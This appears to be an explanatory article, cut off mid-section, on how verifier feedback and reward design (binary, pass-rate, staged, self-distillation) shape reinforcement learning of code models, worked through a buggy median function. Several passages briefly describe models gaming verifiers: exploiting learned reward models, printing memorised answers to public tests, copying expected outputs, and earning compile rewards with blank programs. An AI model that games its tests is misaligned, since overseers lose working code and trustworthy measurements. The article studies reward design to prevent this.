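# Pass-fail rewards and diagnostic feedback in training code agents

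## What a code verifier reports and how a model learns from it

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to program by trial and error. The model writes a program, a second program checks it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make code similar to what passed more likely. The check may return only a pass or fail, or it may also return the number of failed tests, an error message, the input on which the program failed, or a written explanation of the mistake. How much of this information the training uses, and how, can affect how many attempts the model needs, whether it improves on new problems, and how soon it learns to pass the check without solving the problem.

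### Agents, verifiers and tests

A code agent is a language model that acts in a software environment instead of answering once. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, describes the usual arrangement. The agent starts with a task prompt and a codebase inside an isolated container, then takes a series of actions. Each action calls one or more tools, for example to edit a file, run a shell command or search the code, and each call returns a response. The whole series is called a rollout, and its result is the final state of the codebase. Many experiments use a simpler arrangement in which the model writes one program for one problem statement, so the rollout is a single piece of text.

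In both arrangements, the model writes in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of one. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token, given everything in its context. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

A verifier is the program or judge that checks the model's code and reports a result. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and found several kinds of signal in use: execution (does the code compile and pass tests), coverage (how much of a program the tests exercise), similarity to a reference solution, search rankings, and the preferences of a person or model. They recommend execution as the main signal wherever the code can run.

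In practice, code verifiers mostly use unit tests, which call the code with a fixed input and compare the output with the expected one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging programs this way rather than by their resemblance to a reference solution, because any task has many correct programs that look nothing alike. In the paper's experiments, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap.

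Researchers commonly divide the tests into public tests, whose results the model may see while it works, and hidden tests, which are used only for the final score. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two for two reasons. A model that sees a test's expected output can copy it into its next answer, and scoring the model on unseen tests guards against this. Running the full suite after every attempt is also slow.

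Tasks in real repositories have two groups of tests. Some tests fail before the agent starts and should pass once it has fixed the bug or added the feature. Others already pass and should keep passing. *SWE-World* (2026), a system in which a language model simulates the test run, gives a reward of 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise.

### One bug, five reports

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

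```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle element. For a list of odd length, that element is the median. For a list of even length, the median is the average of the two middle elements, but the function returns the upper one. Of the verifier's ten tests, the function passes the seven that use lists of odd length and fails the three that use lists of even length whose two middle values differ. The verifier could report that result in at least five ways.

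| Detail | Report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | failed | everything about the fault |
| Count | 7 of 10 tests passed | which tests failed, and how |
| Category | wrong answer, no crash | on which inputs |
| Failing case | input [1,2,3,4], expected 2.5, got 3 | the rule behind the case |
| Critique | for lists of even length, average the two middle values | little, if the critique is right |

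The order is only roughly one of increasing detail. The count and the category give different information. A function that crashes on three inputs could also get "7 of 10", and one that fails all ten tests could get "wrong answer, no crash". The failing case is more reliable than the critique because it records what the program actually returned, but the reader must work out the rule from it. The critique includes the rule, but its writer may have misjudged the cause.

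Existing verifiers cover much of this range. *RLTF* (2023), an early system for training on unit tests, sorts results into errors, failures and passes, with subtypes such as syntax errors and timeouts. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues built a verifier for programming problems that follows the style of LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. For one crash, it reported the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the last input the program received.

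Code reported only as "failed" can still get much of the task right. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs by a model, before its training, on a benchmark of software tasks. In 84% of them, the agent broke none of the tests that had passed at the start. The median failed run passed 86% of its target tests, so the median function, at 70%, did slightly worse than was typical there.

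### From a reward to a change in the weights

The most direct way to use a report is to turn it into a reward, a number attached to the rollout. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the two rewards most relevant here in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The binary reward, which they call the conventional approach, is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. The median function gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.7.

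Policy-gradient methods then update the weights by sampling rollouts from the current policy and comparing each reward with a baseline. If a rollout did better than the baseline, the update makes each of its tokens a little more probable in the context where the model wrote it. If the rollout did worse, the tokens become a little less probable. The difference from the baseline, called the advantage, determines the direction and strength of the update. Because the method needs the reward's value but not its derivative, an ordinary compiler or test suite can supply the reward. The model also does not need to be shown a correct program, but it must then find one by itself.

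Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Gehring and colleagues used, trains an additional model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same task and uses the group's own average. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model that it trained this way, the advantage of rollout i is

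$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r stands for the rewards and std for their standard deviation. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

For example, a group of four attempts at the median task might include one correct program, one with the even-length bug, one that does not sort the list and passes three tests, and one that does not run because of a syntax error. With binary rewards, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. With pass-rate rewards, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.381.

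| Attempt | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.31 |
| Even-length bug | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | +0.53 |
| Forgets to sort | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.53 |
| Syntax error | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.31 |

Under the binary reward, the update pushes the nearly correct function down exactly as hard as the one that does not run. Under the pass-rate reward it pushes the nearly correct function up, bug included. (If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the model nothing.)

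Either way, GRPO with one reward per rollout gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the buggy function, the correct line that sorts the list gets the same advantage as the incorrect line that picks the element. A single reward for the whole attempt does little to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In a group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, a lone success has an advantage of 3.87, but if eight attempts succeed, each has an advantage of 1. Cursor's team dropped the division for a related reason. Its rewards also cover matters such as coding style, so four correct attempts might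 earn 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. After the division, the last one would have an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed outright while the other three passed. Hübotter and colleagues also omit the division, so "GRPO" in recent work may mean either version.

### Measuring the result with pass@k

The usual measure of a trained model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task passes all tests. One could sample exactly k attempts per task and count the tasks with a success, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed sampling a larger number n, counting the c attempts that pass, and computing

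$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. If a model writes ten median functions and two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut of 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Pass@k depends heavily on k, the number of programs sampled per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A high pass@100 means that the model can often write a correct program within 100 tries, but someone still needs the tests to pick it out. For a user who wants one working answer, the relevant figure is first-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks solved in one try before any feedback.

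### Three routes into the weights

A reward is one of three ways a verifier's report can affect a model's weights, and it conveys only a little of the report. "Failed" becomes 0, "7 of 10" becomes 0.7, and a designer can assign different penalties to a crash and a wrong answer. A failing input or a critique has no natural numerical value, so a reward loses most of its content.

Alternatively, the model can read the report during the attempt. In the set-up of Gehring and colleagues, the model writes a program and the verifier runs the public tests. If any fail, the system adds the failures to the conversation and the model tries again, up to a total of three attempts. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the full set of tests determines the reward, which is 1 if everything passes and −1 if anything fails. A small penalty discourages replies that contain no valid code. For the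 median function, the model would read that [1,2,3,4] should give 2.5 but gave 3, and could then try to repair the last line.

The feedback text becomes part of the model's context, but only the reward drives the weight update. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the training objective would be just as well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback, and that a policy might learn to ignore the feedback. This method trains the skill of using reports, which is valuable if the model will have them in deployment, as a code agent that can run tests usually will and a model that must answer in one attempt will not.

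The remaining method turns the report into a training target. Hübotter and colleagues do this by self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when shown extra information. The policy first writes an attempt without help. Then, with the verifier's report in its context, the same model recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt. In this second role the model is the teacher, and the report is its privileged information, which the policy will not have when deployed. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the policy.

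As an invented example, suppose that after the sorting line in the median function, the policy gives `return` a probability of 0.6 and `if` a probability of 0.1. The teacher, whose input includes the failing case, gives `return` 0.15 and `if` 0.5, because the code now needs a branch for even lengths. The advantages are −1.39 for `return` and +1.61 for `if`, while those for the tokens in the sorting line are close to zero because the teacher and policy agree on them. Training therefore changes the policy mainly where the code went wrong, and it raises the probability of `if`, which the model did not write.

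All this depends on the teacher being better than the same model without the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) states the condition that, on average, the model must succeed at least as often after seeing the feedback as without it. Song and colleagues build the target in other ways. They train the policy on the revised answers it writes after reading a critique, or train it to predict the critique. They tested both methods on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, but not on code.

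### What the verifier reports and where the report goes

What a verifier reports is a separate question from how the report reaches the model, which can be as text to read or as a reward. Papers often merge the two questions by presenting a choice between binary rewards and rich feedback. The system of Gehring and colleagues uses both, giving the model rich feedback to read and an all-or-nothing reward. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) instead combines one failing public test, which the model reads after each attempt, with a reward equal to the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

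One system can use all the routes at once. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a commercial code agent that receives a reward for the whole rollout and sees its tools' responses along the way. When the agent calls a tool that does not exist, it gets the response "Tool not found" and continues, and among hundreds of calls the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point in the rollout, listing the available tools, and trains the policy towards the probabilities that the model produces with the hint in its context. If such an agent improves, the result alone does not show which route caused the improvement.

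The distinction is harder to see because "reinforcement learning from execution feedback" may mean either that test results set the reward or that the model reads them. Gehring and colleagues use "execution feedback" for what the model reads. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to CodeRL, a 2022 system that uses unit tests for the reward. A few paragraphs later, it describes its own models as writing programs "without execution feedback", meaning that they read none, although they also learn from test-based rewards. Masud and colleagues place CodeRL and RLEF in a single category because execution supplies the reward in both. The acronym RLTF also refers both to a 2023 system that turns unit-test results into rewards and to the work of Song and colleagues, which uses critiques as training targets.

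### Why binary rewards became the standard

The early systems used more than pass-fail rewards. CodeRL used graded penalties, and RLTF (2023) tied its penalties to the category of error. Chambon and colleagues now describe reinforcement learning for code correctness as "established", by which they mean the basic method of generating a program, running it against hidden tests, and rewarding it if it passes. According to them, later work with GRPO showed that binary rewards scale.

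DeepSeek's reports give some of the reasons for using rule-based rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) favours fixed rules, such as running test cases, wherever they apply, because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy learns to exploit them in long training runs and retraining them takes computing power. The share of problems that the model solved in one try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with simple rule-based rewards, though the problems came from a mathematics competition and did not test coding.

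This argument favours tests over learned judges, but it doesn't favour binary rewards over pass-rate rewards, since both come from tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the developers of DeepCoder, an open code model, gave no partial credit so that the model would not learn to print memorised answers to the public tests, which is one of many ways to game a verifier. A binary reward also matches the usual measure of success, since its average over rollouts on a set of tasks is the model's pass@1 on those tasks. With a pass-rate reward, by contrast, a policy can raise its average from 0.7 to 0.8 without solving any additional tasks.

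## How much a pass or a fail can teach

A binary reward indicates only whether a whole program passes or fails, so a single attempt provides at most one bit of information. It usually provides less, because the result is often predictable. If a model solves a task in one try out of a hundred, another failure adds very little information.

### The information in one result

Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is. When an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

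$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.1 and about 0.08 at p = 0.01. In the last case a pass would carry 6.6 bits, but it turns up only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014.

An essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *bits per sample*, compares pass-fail feedback with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.01 that is 6.6 bits every time, about eighty times the average from a pass-fail result. The comparison assumes a one-token answer with a single correct value, so it is only a rough guide for programs. The essay also argues for plotting p on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. A model that improves from one success in 100,000 tries to one in two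 therefore spends most of that training at pass rates so low that a pass-fail result gives almost no information.

### Groups that produce no update

GRPO can waste even this much, since a group in which every rollout earns the same reward produces no update. With N independent attempts, that happens if all of them pass, which has probability p^N, or if all of them fail, which has probability (1−p)^N. The two cases exclude each other, so

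$$P(\text{no update}) = p^N + (1-p)^N$$

| Pass probability | Bits per attempt | Groups of 8 with no update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |

At p = 0.01, doubling the group size to 16 lowers the share of wasted groups only from 92% to 85%. The formula is symmetric, so a task the model solves 99% of the time produces the same share of wasted groups as one it solves 1% of the time. A training set split evenly between these two kinds of task has a seemingly ideal average pass rate of 50%, but 92% of its groups of eight teach the model nothing.

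Song and colleagues also derive the formula for the revised answers that a model writes after reading a critique. If the critique is so good that 99% of revisions succeed, every revision succeeds in 92% of groups of eight. A baseline computed from those revisions then cancels the reward, so very good feedback produces little training. They instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which stays below 1 as long as the model sometimes fails without a critique.

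### One number for thousands of tokens

Even when a group contains both passes and failures, the update spreads very little information over a lot of text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quantifies this. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so a pass-fail reward provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that run to a million tokens, the reward provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text, provides about 3 bits per token for most of its duration.

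The reward for a single attempt gives no hint as to which tokens mattered, but comparing attempts does. Suppose eight attempts at the median function include two correct programs, five with the even-length bug and one that forgets to sort. With binary rewards, and without the division by the standard deviation, each correct program has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The line that averages the two middle elements occurs only in the two correct programs, so its total advantage is +1.5. The line that returns the upper middle element gets −1.25. The sorting line occurs in the correct programs and in the five with the even-length bug, so it gets 2 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = +0.25. This ranking is sensible, at least in this simplified picture, which treats a line as the same thing wherever it occurs. In a long program, thousands of choices vary at once and many will coincide with success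 by chance, so it takes more attempts to average out the coincidences.

How many more depends on how rare successes are. Song and colleagues measure the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the update along any one direction in the space of weights. This is the average push in that direction divided by the typical (root-mean-square) push from a single rollout. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, failures contribute nothing. The average push is therefore p times the average among successes, while the typical push is √p times its value among successes. Since an average cannot exceed a root mean square,

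$$\text{SNR} \le \frac{p}{\sqrt{p}} = \sqrt{p}$$

The number of rollouts needed to estimate even the sign of one component of the gradient grows as 1/SNR², and so at least as 1/p. This is on the order of 100 rollouts at p = 0.01 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. Subtracting a baseline of p from every reward changes the bound on the SNR to √p/(1−p), which is almost the same for small p.

Their other result concerns a problem that more rollouts do not fix. When the reward is 0 or 1, the gradient is an average over successful attempts only. If those attempts are similar, they push the model's internal representation in just a few directions, and the reward provides little information about the others. If the next improvement requires movement in one of those other directions, training can plateau even with a perfectly estimated gradient. According to the same analysis, training the model to predict critiques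 does move the representation in those directions.

The proofs assume an idealised model with a log-linear policy, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is, up to a constant, a linear function of learned features. They also assume frozen rollouts, all sampled from the starting model. Real training breaks this second assumption as soon as it improves the model, since a rise in p from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the 1/p requirement tenfold. The claim about critiques also assumes that the critiques vary along the neglected directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Song and colleagues state that they do not prove an increase in reward. The results are best read as an explanation of why training on hard tasks starts slowly.

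### About one bit per episode

A more general limit applies to everything a policy gradient can learn from one attempt. John Schulman explained it in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The update from a rollout is the advantage multiplied by the direction that would make the rollout's tokens more probable. The training program can compute the direction without running any tests, so only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function. The update therefore cannot contain more information about that function than the advantage does. This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that no computation on a message can add information about its source. If the advantage can take B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits, regardless of the size of the model or the length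 of the program.

Pass-fail rewards supply little information over a whole training run. One of the study's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest possible LoRA for that model has 3 million weights, so Schulman expected it to perform as well as training all the weights, and on mathematics it did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, its rewards would have supplied at most two-thirds of a megabyte of information.

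These are upper bounds, and a policy that never succeeds gets zero bits from its failures. Schulman notes that the limit may hold only for policy gradients with one reward at the end, and that an algorithm that learns to predict its observations might extract far more information. The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues is not subject to the one-bit limit for a different reason: its advantages vary from token to token and depend on the text of the verifier's report.

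### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can make useful progress even with a limit this low. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, inside a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on a set of school-level mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained on written solutions. Some of the gain may be due to answer format, since another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88% on the same test. The paper also notes that pretraining for this family of models may have included similar problems. Either way, the model needed very little new information to improve.

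Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of information each signal carries. The k attempts at a problem yield at most k·H(p) bits, but all of those bits are about success. Over repeated sampling, the features that matter for success stay correlated with the reward, and the others average out. A written solution contains far more information, but nothing in it separates the method from the wording, so the model has to learn both.

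*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that labels itself speculative, makes much the same argument. It adds that reinforcement learning can succeed only where the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does, so earlier training must first raise the pass rate from near zero. That seems right, but one piece of the post's evidence is weaker than it looks. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives it a target for every token, and the post takes the poorer results of this method as a sign that the extra bits are noise. Song and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning amounts to a policy gradient in which successes have an advantage of 1 and failures 0. Both methods therefore start from the same pass-fail results, and fine-tuning may do worse because it has no baseline and ignores the failures.

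### Formal results on fuller feedback

To examine how much faster a learner could go with more than a pass or a fail, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that chooses an action, reads text feedback on it and never sees the reward. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those the feedback contradicts. They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward can still be uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones.

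The main example is a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with n options for each step and a reward only if every step is right. The last column below uses n = 10 and L = 5. The results are upper bounds that leave out constants, so the numbers are only a rough guide to scale.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | n^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | nL | 50 |
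| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner that is told only whether its answer is right or wrong has to try whole combinations of steps. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can settle one step at a time, and a correction removes the guessing within each step. Xu and colleagues also prove that fuller feedback never makes the problem harder by their measure, as long as the feedback lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

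The proofs assume that the learner can work out the reward each hypothesis implies, can judge whether a text contradicts a hypothesis, and receives feedback that on average fits the true hypothesis best. A critic that regularly misdiagnoses bugs would violate the last assumption. The learner in the theory also reads feedback in its context without changing any weights, and the experiments used the games Battleship and Minesweeper, not code. Perhaps the biggest gap is that n^L applies to a learner with no idea where to start. A pretrained model that already passes one time in ten will succeed after about ten attempts, however many programs are possible. The measure is also not a lower bound, since Xu and colleagues describe a task for which it is infinite even though the feedback reveals the answer at once.

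*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when a learner gathers its own data as it goes, learning from a numerical reward for the final outcome can be exponentially harder than learning from a reward at every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that it is no harder, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, when the learner instead has a fixed dataset that already covers the steps a good policy would take. Jia and colleagues fit step-by-step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals.

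That coverage condition is hard for a language model to meet. The state at each step is all the text so far, so the data covers the last step of a good program only if the whole program appears in it reasonably often. In practice, this again requires that p not be tiny. Where the condition holds, a pass-fail reward loses much less than the exponential results suggest.

### The useful part of a report

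By the data processing inequality, a reward computed from a test report cannot carry more information than the report itself. But the size of the report is only an upper bound on how much an agent can learn from it. A stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed, might run to forty lines, with one pointing to the faulty line of code and the rest giving file paths inside the test framework, which carry information only about the test machine.

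What matters is the useful information: how much the report reduces a reader's uncertainty about the correct program, given the problem statement and the failed attempt. If C is the correct program, F the report, x the problem and y the attempt, this is

$$I(C; F \mid x, y) = H(C \mid x, y) - H(C \mid x, y, F)$$

Suppose a model assigns the same probability of being right to each of sixteen versions of the median function, including the one it wrote. Its uncertainty is then 4 bits.

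| Report | Versions left | Useful bits |
|---|---|---|
| failed | 15 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 10 tests passed | 8 | 1.0 |
| input [1,2,3,4], expected 2.5, got 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| input [1,2,3,10], expected 2.5, got 3 | 1 | 4.0 |

The sixteen and the eight are made up, but the three follows from the test input. For the list [1,2,3,4], 2.5 is the average of the two middle elements, of the whole list, and of the smallest and largest elements, so the report leaves three rules open. With [1,2,3,10], those rules give 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and only the first matches the expected output of 2.5. The two reports differ in a single number, so the choice of test input can matter more than the length of the message.

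Adding more possible values to a reward does not guarantee more useful information either. A count out of ten tests can take eleven values, which allows up to 3.5 bits, but in the example it provides only 1 bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a 32-bit reward could provide up to 32 bits, but a model might use only a few of them. In experiments on code, the denser pass-rate reward did not raise final scores.

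How much a result teaches also depends on the model that receives it. A model that can correctly define a median but left the case of even-length lists out of its code might find the mistake from "failed" alone.

A correct critique would also provide the full 4 bits here, but an incorrect one could lead the model to discard the right program. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) guards against this by testing the proposals it extracts from a text before relying on them. On a film-recommendation task limited to twenty evaluated outputs, the method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for the prompting baselines. When some proposals were corrupted, it also did better than simply accumulating them, as long as its check for false ones stayed reliable. None of the test tasks involved code, but for code a test suite could serve as that check.

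Even accurate feedback can produce a harmful update if the training rule uses it badly. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for self-distillation with a choice among three answers, which earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In an example with invented numbers, the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average reward of 0.25. A teacher given the feedback chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.01 and 0.59, for a clearly better average of 0.405. It differs from the policy most in how rarely it gives the middle answer. A small idealised step towards this teacher, using reverse KL divergence (a common measure of the distance between two distributions), mainly takes probability away from that answer. For every 10 percentage points removed, about 3 go to the best answer and 7 to the worst, and the average reward falls by about 0.02. If the teacher stayed fixed, further steps would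 eventually raise the policy's average reward to 0.405. In self-distillation, however, the teacher changes along with the policy, so the policy is not guaranteed to recover the early loss.

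## Partial credit for partly correct programs

A binary reward gives the median function the same zero as a program that does not run, and it produces no update when every attempt in a group fails. Designers have tried to avoid both problems by grading failed programs. The grade may depend on the type of error, the number of tests passed, or a check that never runs the code, but in each case the verifier's report is reduced to one number per program.

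### Grading by type of error

*CodeRL* (2022) trained a model of 770 million parameters with a four-level scale:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{the code does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{it crashes when run} \\ -0.3 & \text{it fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

The median function and a function that always returns 0 both get −0.3, because the scale does not count how many tests a program passes. CodeRL then subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing its most probable next token. If the baseline program crashes, the median function has an advantage of +0.3. If the baseline program is correct, the advantage is −1.3. Training can therefore make the same imperfect program more probable early on and less probable later.

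CodeRL also tried to locate the mistake. A smaller model, the critic, learns to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. CodeRL multiplies each token's update by the probability that the critic assigns, at that token, to the outcome that actually occurred. Ideally, the critic would assign the highest probability to a failed test around the last line of the median function, so the updates would be weighted most heavily there.

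PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), kept the four levels but added two measures of resemblance to a reference solution, because its designers considered the compiler signal too sparse. One is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the program. The other is the share of its data-flow links, which record where each variable's value comes from. The reward at the end of the program is

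$$R = R_{\text{levels}} + R_{\text{syntax}} + R_{\text{data flow}} - \beta R_{\text{KL}}$$

where the last term penalises drift from the original model. Suppose the median function matched 60% of the subtrees and 75% of the data flow. It would get −0.3 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.05 before the penalty, whereas a correct program with an unrelated structure could get as little as 1. Resemblance can thus outweigh correctness, much as it did with the textual-overlap scores that Chen and colleagues criticised.

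Other early systems used compiler feedback without running tests. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) gave code +1 if it compiled and −1 if it did not. The median function and a string of blank spaces both get +1 under this scheme. Reinforcement learning readily exploits this, so the paper had to modify the reward. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), Jain, Adiole and colleagues placed the −1 at the first compile error and cut off the rest of the program, so that the penalty fell near the mistake. Since "many ridiculous programs compile", they had a second model compare each compilable program with a reference and score it between −1 and 1.

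*Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) still used the four-level scale with the same values. According to *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025), however, this family of methods still had sparse rewards and unstable training.

### Counting and weighting the tests

The pass-rate reward ignores the type of error and counts the tests passed. A common variant gives harder tests a larger weight:

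$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where s_k is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the weight of that test. With equal weights, this is the ordinary pass rate. If the three even-length tests that the median function fails have a weight of 3 and the other seven a weight of 1, its reward drops from 0.7 to 7/16, or 0.44.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combines error categories with a count of passed tests. Code that parses gets 0.2, code that runs without crashing gets 0.4, and code that prints anything gets 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is multiplied by the share of tests passed. The median function would get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 if it were rewritten to print its result.

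| Reward | Syntax error | Median function | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four levels | −1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Compiles or not | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Hard tests count triple | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Staged | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |

Because training subtracts a baseline, a program's position between the worst and best scores is what matters. The median function lies 35% of the way up the four-level scale and 88% up the staged one. The evidence for the staged version is very limited. In a 20-prompt pilot, the best model passed at least one test on only one prompt, and the other models passed no tests.

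### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

Li and colleagues compared the binary and pass-rate rewards, keeping all other settings the same. They trained on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested on 403 newer ones. The base models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its outputs. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem.

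Li and colleagues trained all three models with GRPO. For the distilled model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which uses the average reward of the other 15 rollouts as each rollout's baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the final scores in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
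|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, three of the four differences are 0.3 points or less, and in the fourth the binary reward scores 2.2 points higher. On pass@16, the binary reward scores about 2 points higher in every comparison.

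With GRPO, the distilled model improved faster at first under the pass-rate reward than under the binary reward, but the binary run caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages of partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

The distilled model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. If a problem counts as solved when at least one sampled program passes every test, the two GRPO runs agreed on 97% of the training problems. Of the 97 problems on which they differed, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45. The runs agreed on 94% of the test problems. The binary run alone solved 15 and the pass-rate run alone solved 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

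Two refinements made little difference on the same model. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4 and a pass@16 of 55.3. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward afterwards gave 40.6 and 57.8, nearly the same as using the binary reward throughout. Li and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each reward, and they studied competition-style problems, not agents working in repositories.

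### Why a denser reward did not help

Many programs passed some tests but not all. Among the groups that produced any update, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47% of the rollouts in those groups had an intermediate score.

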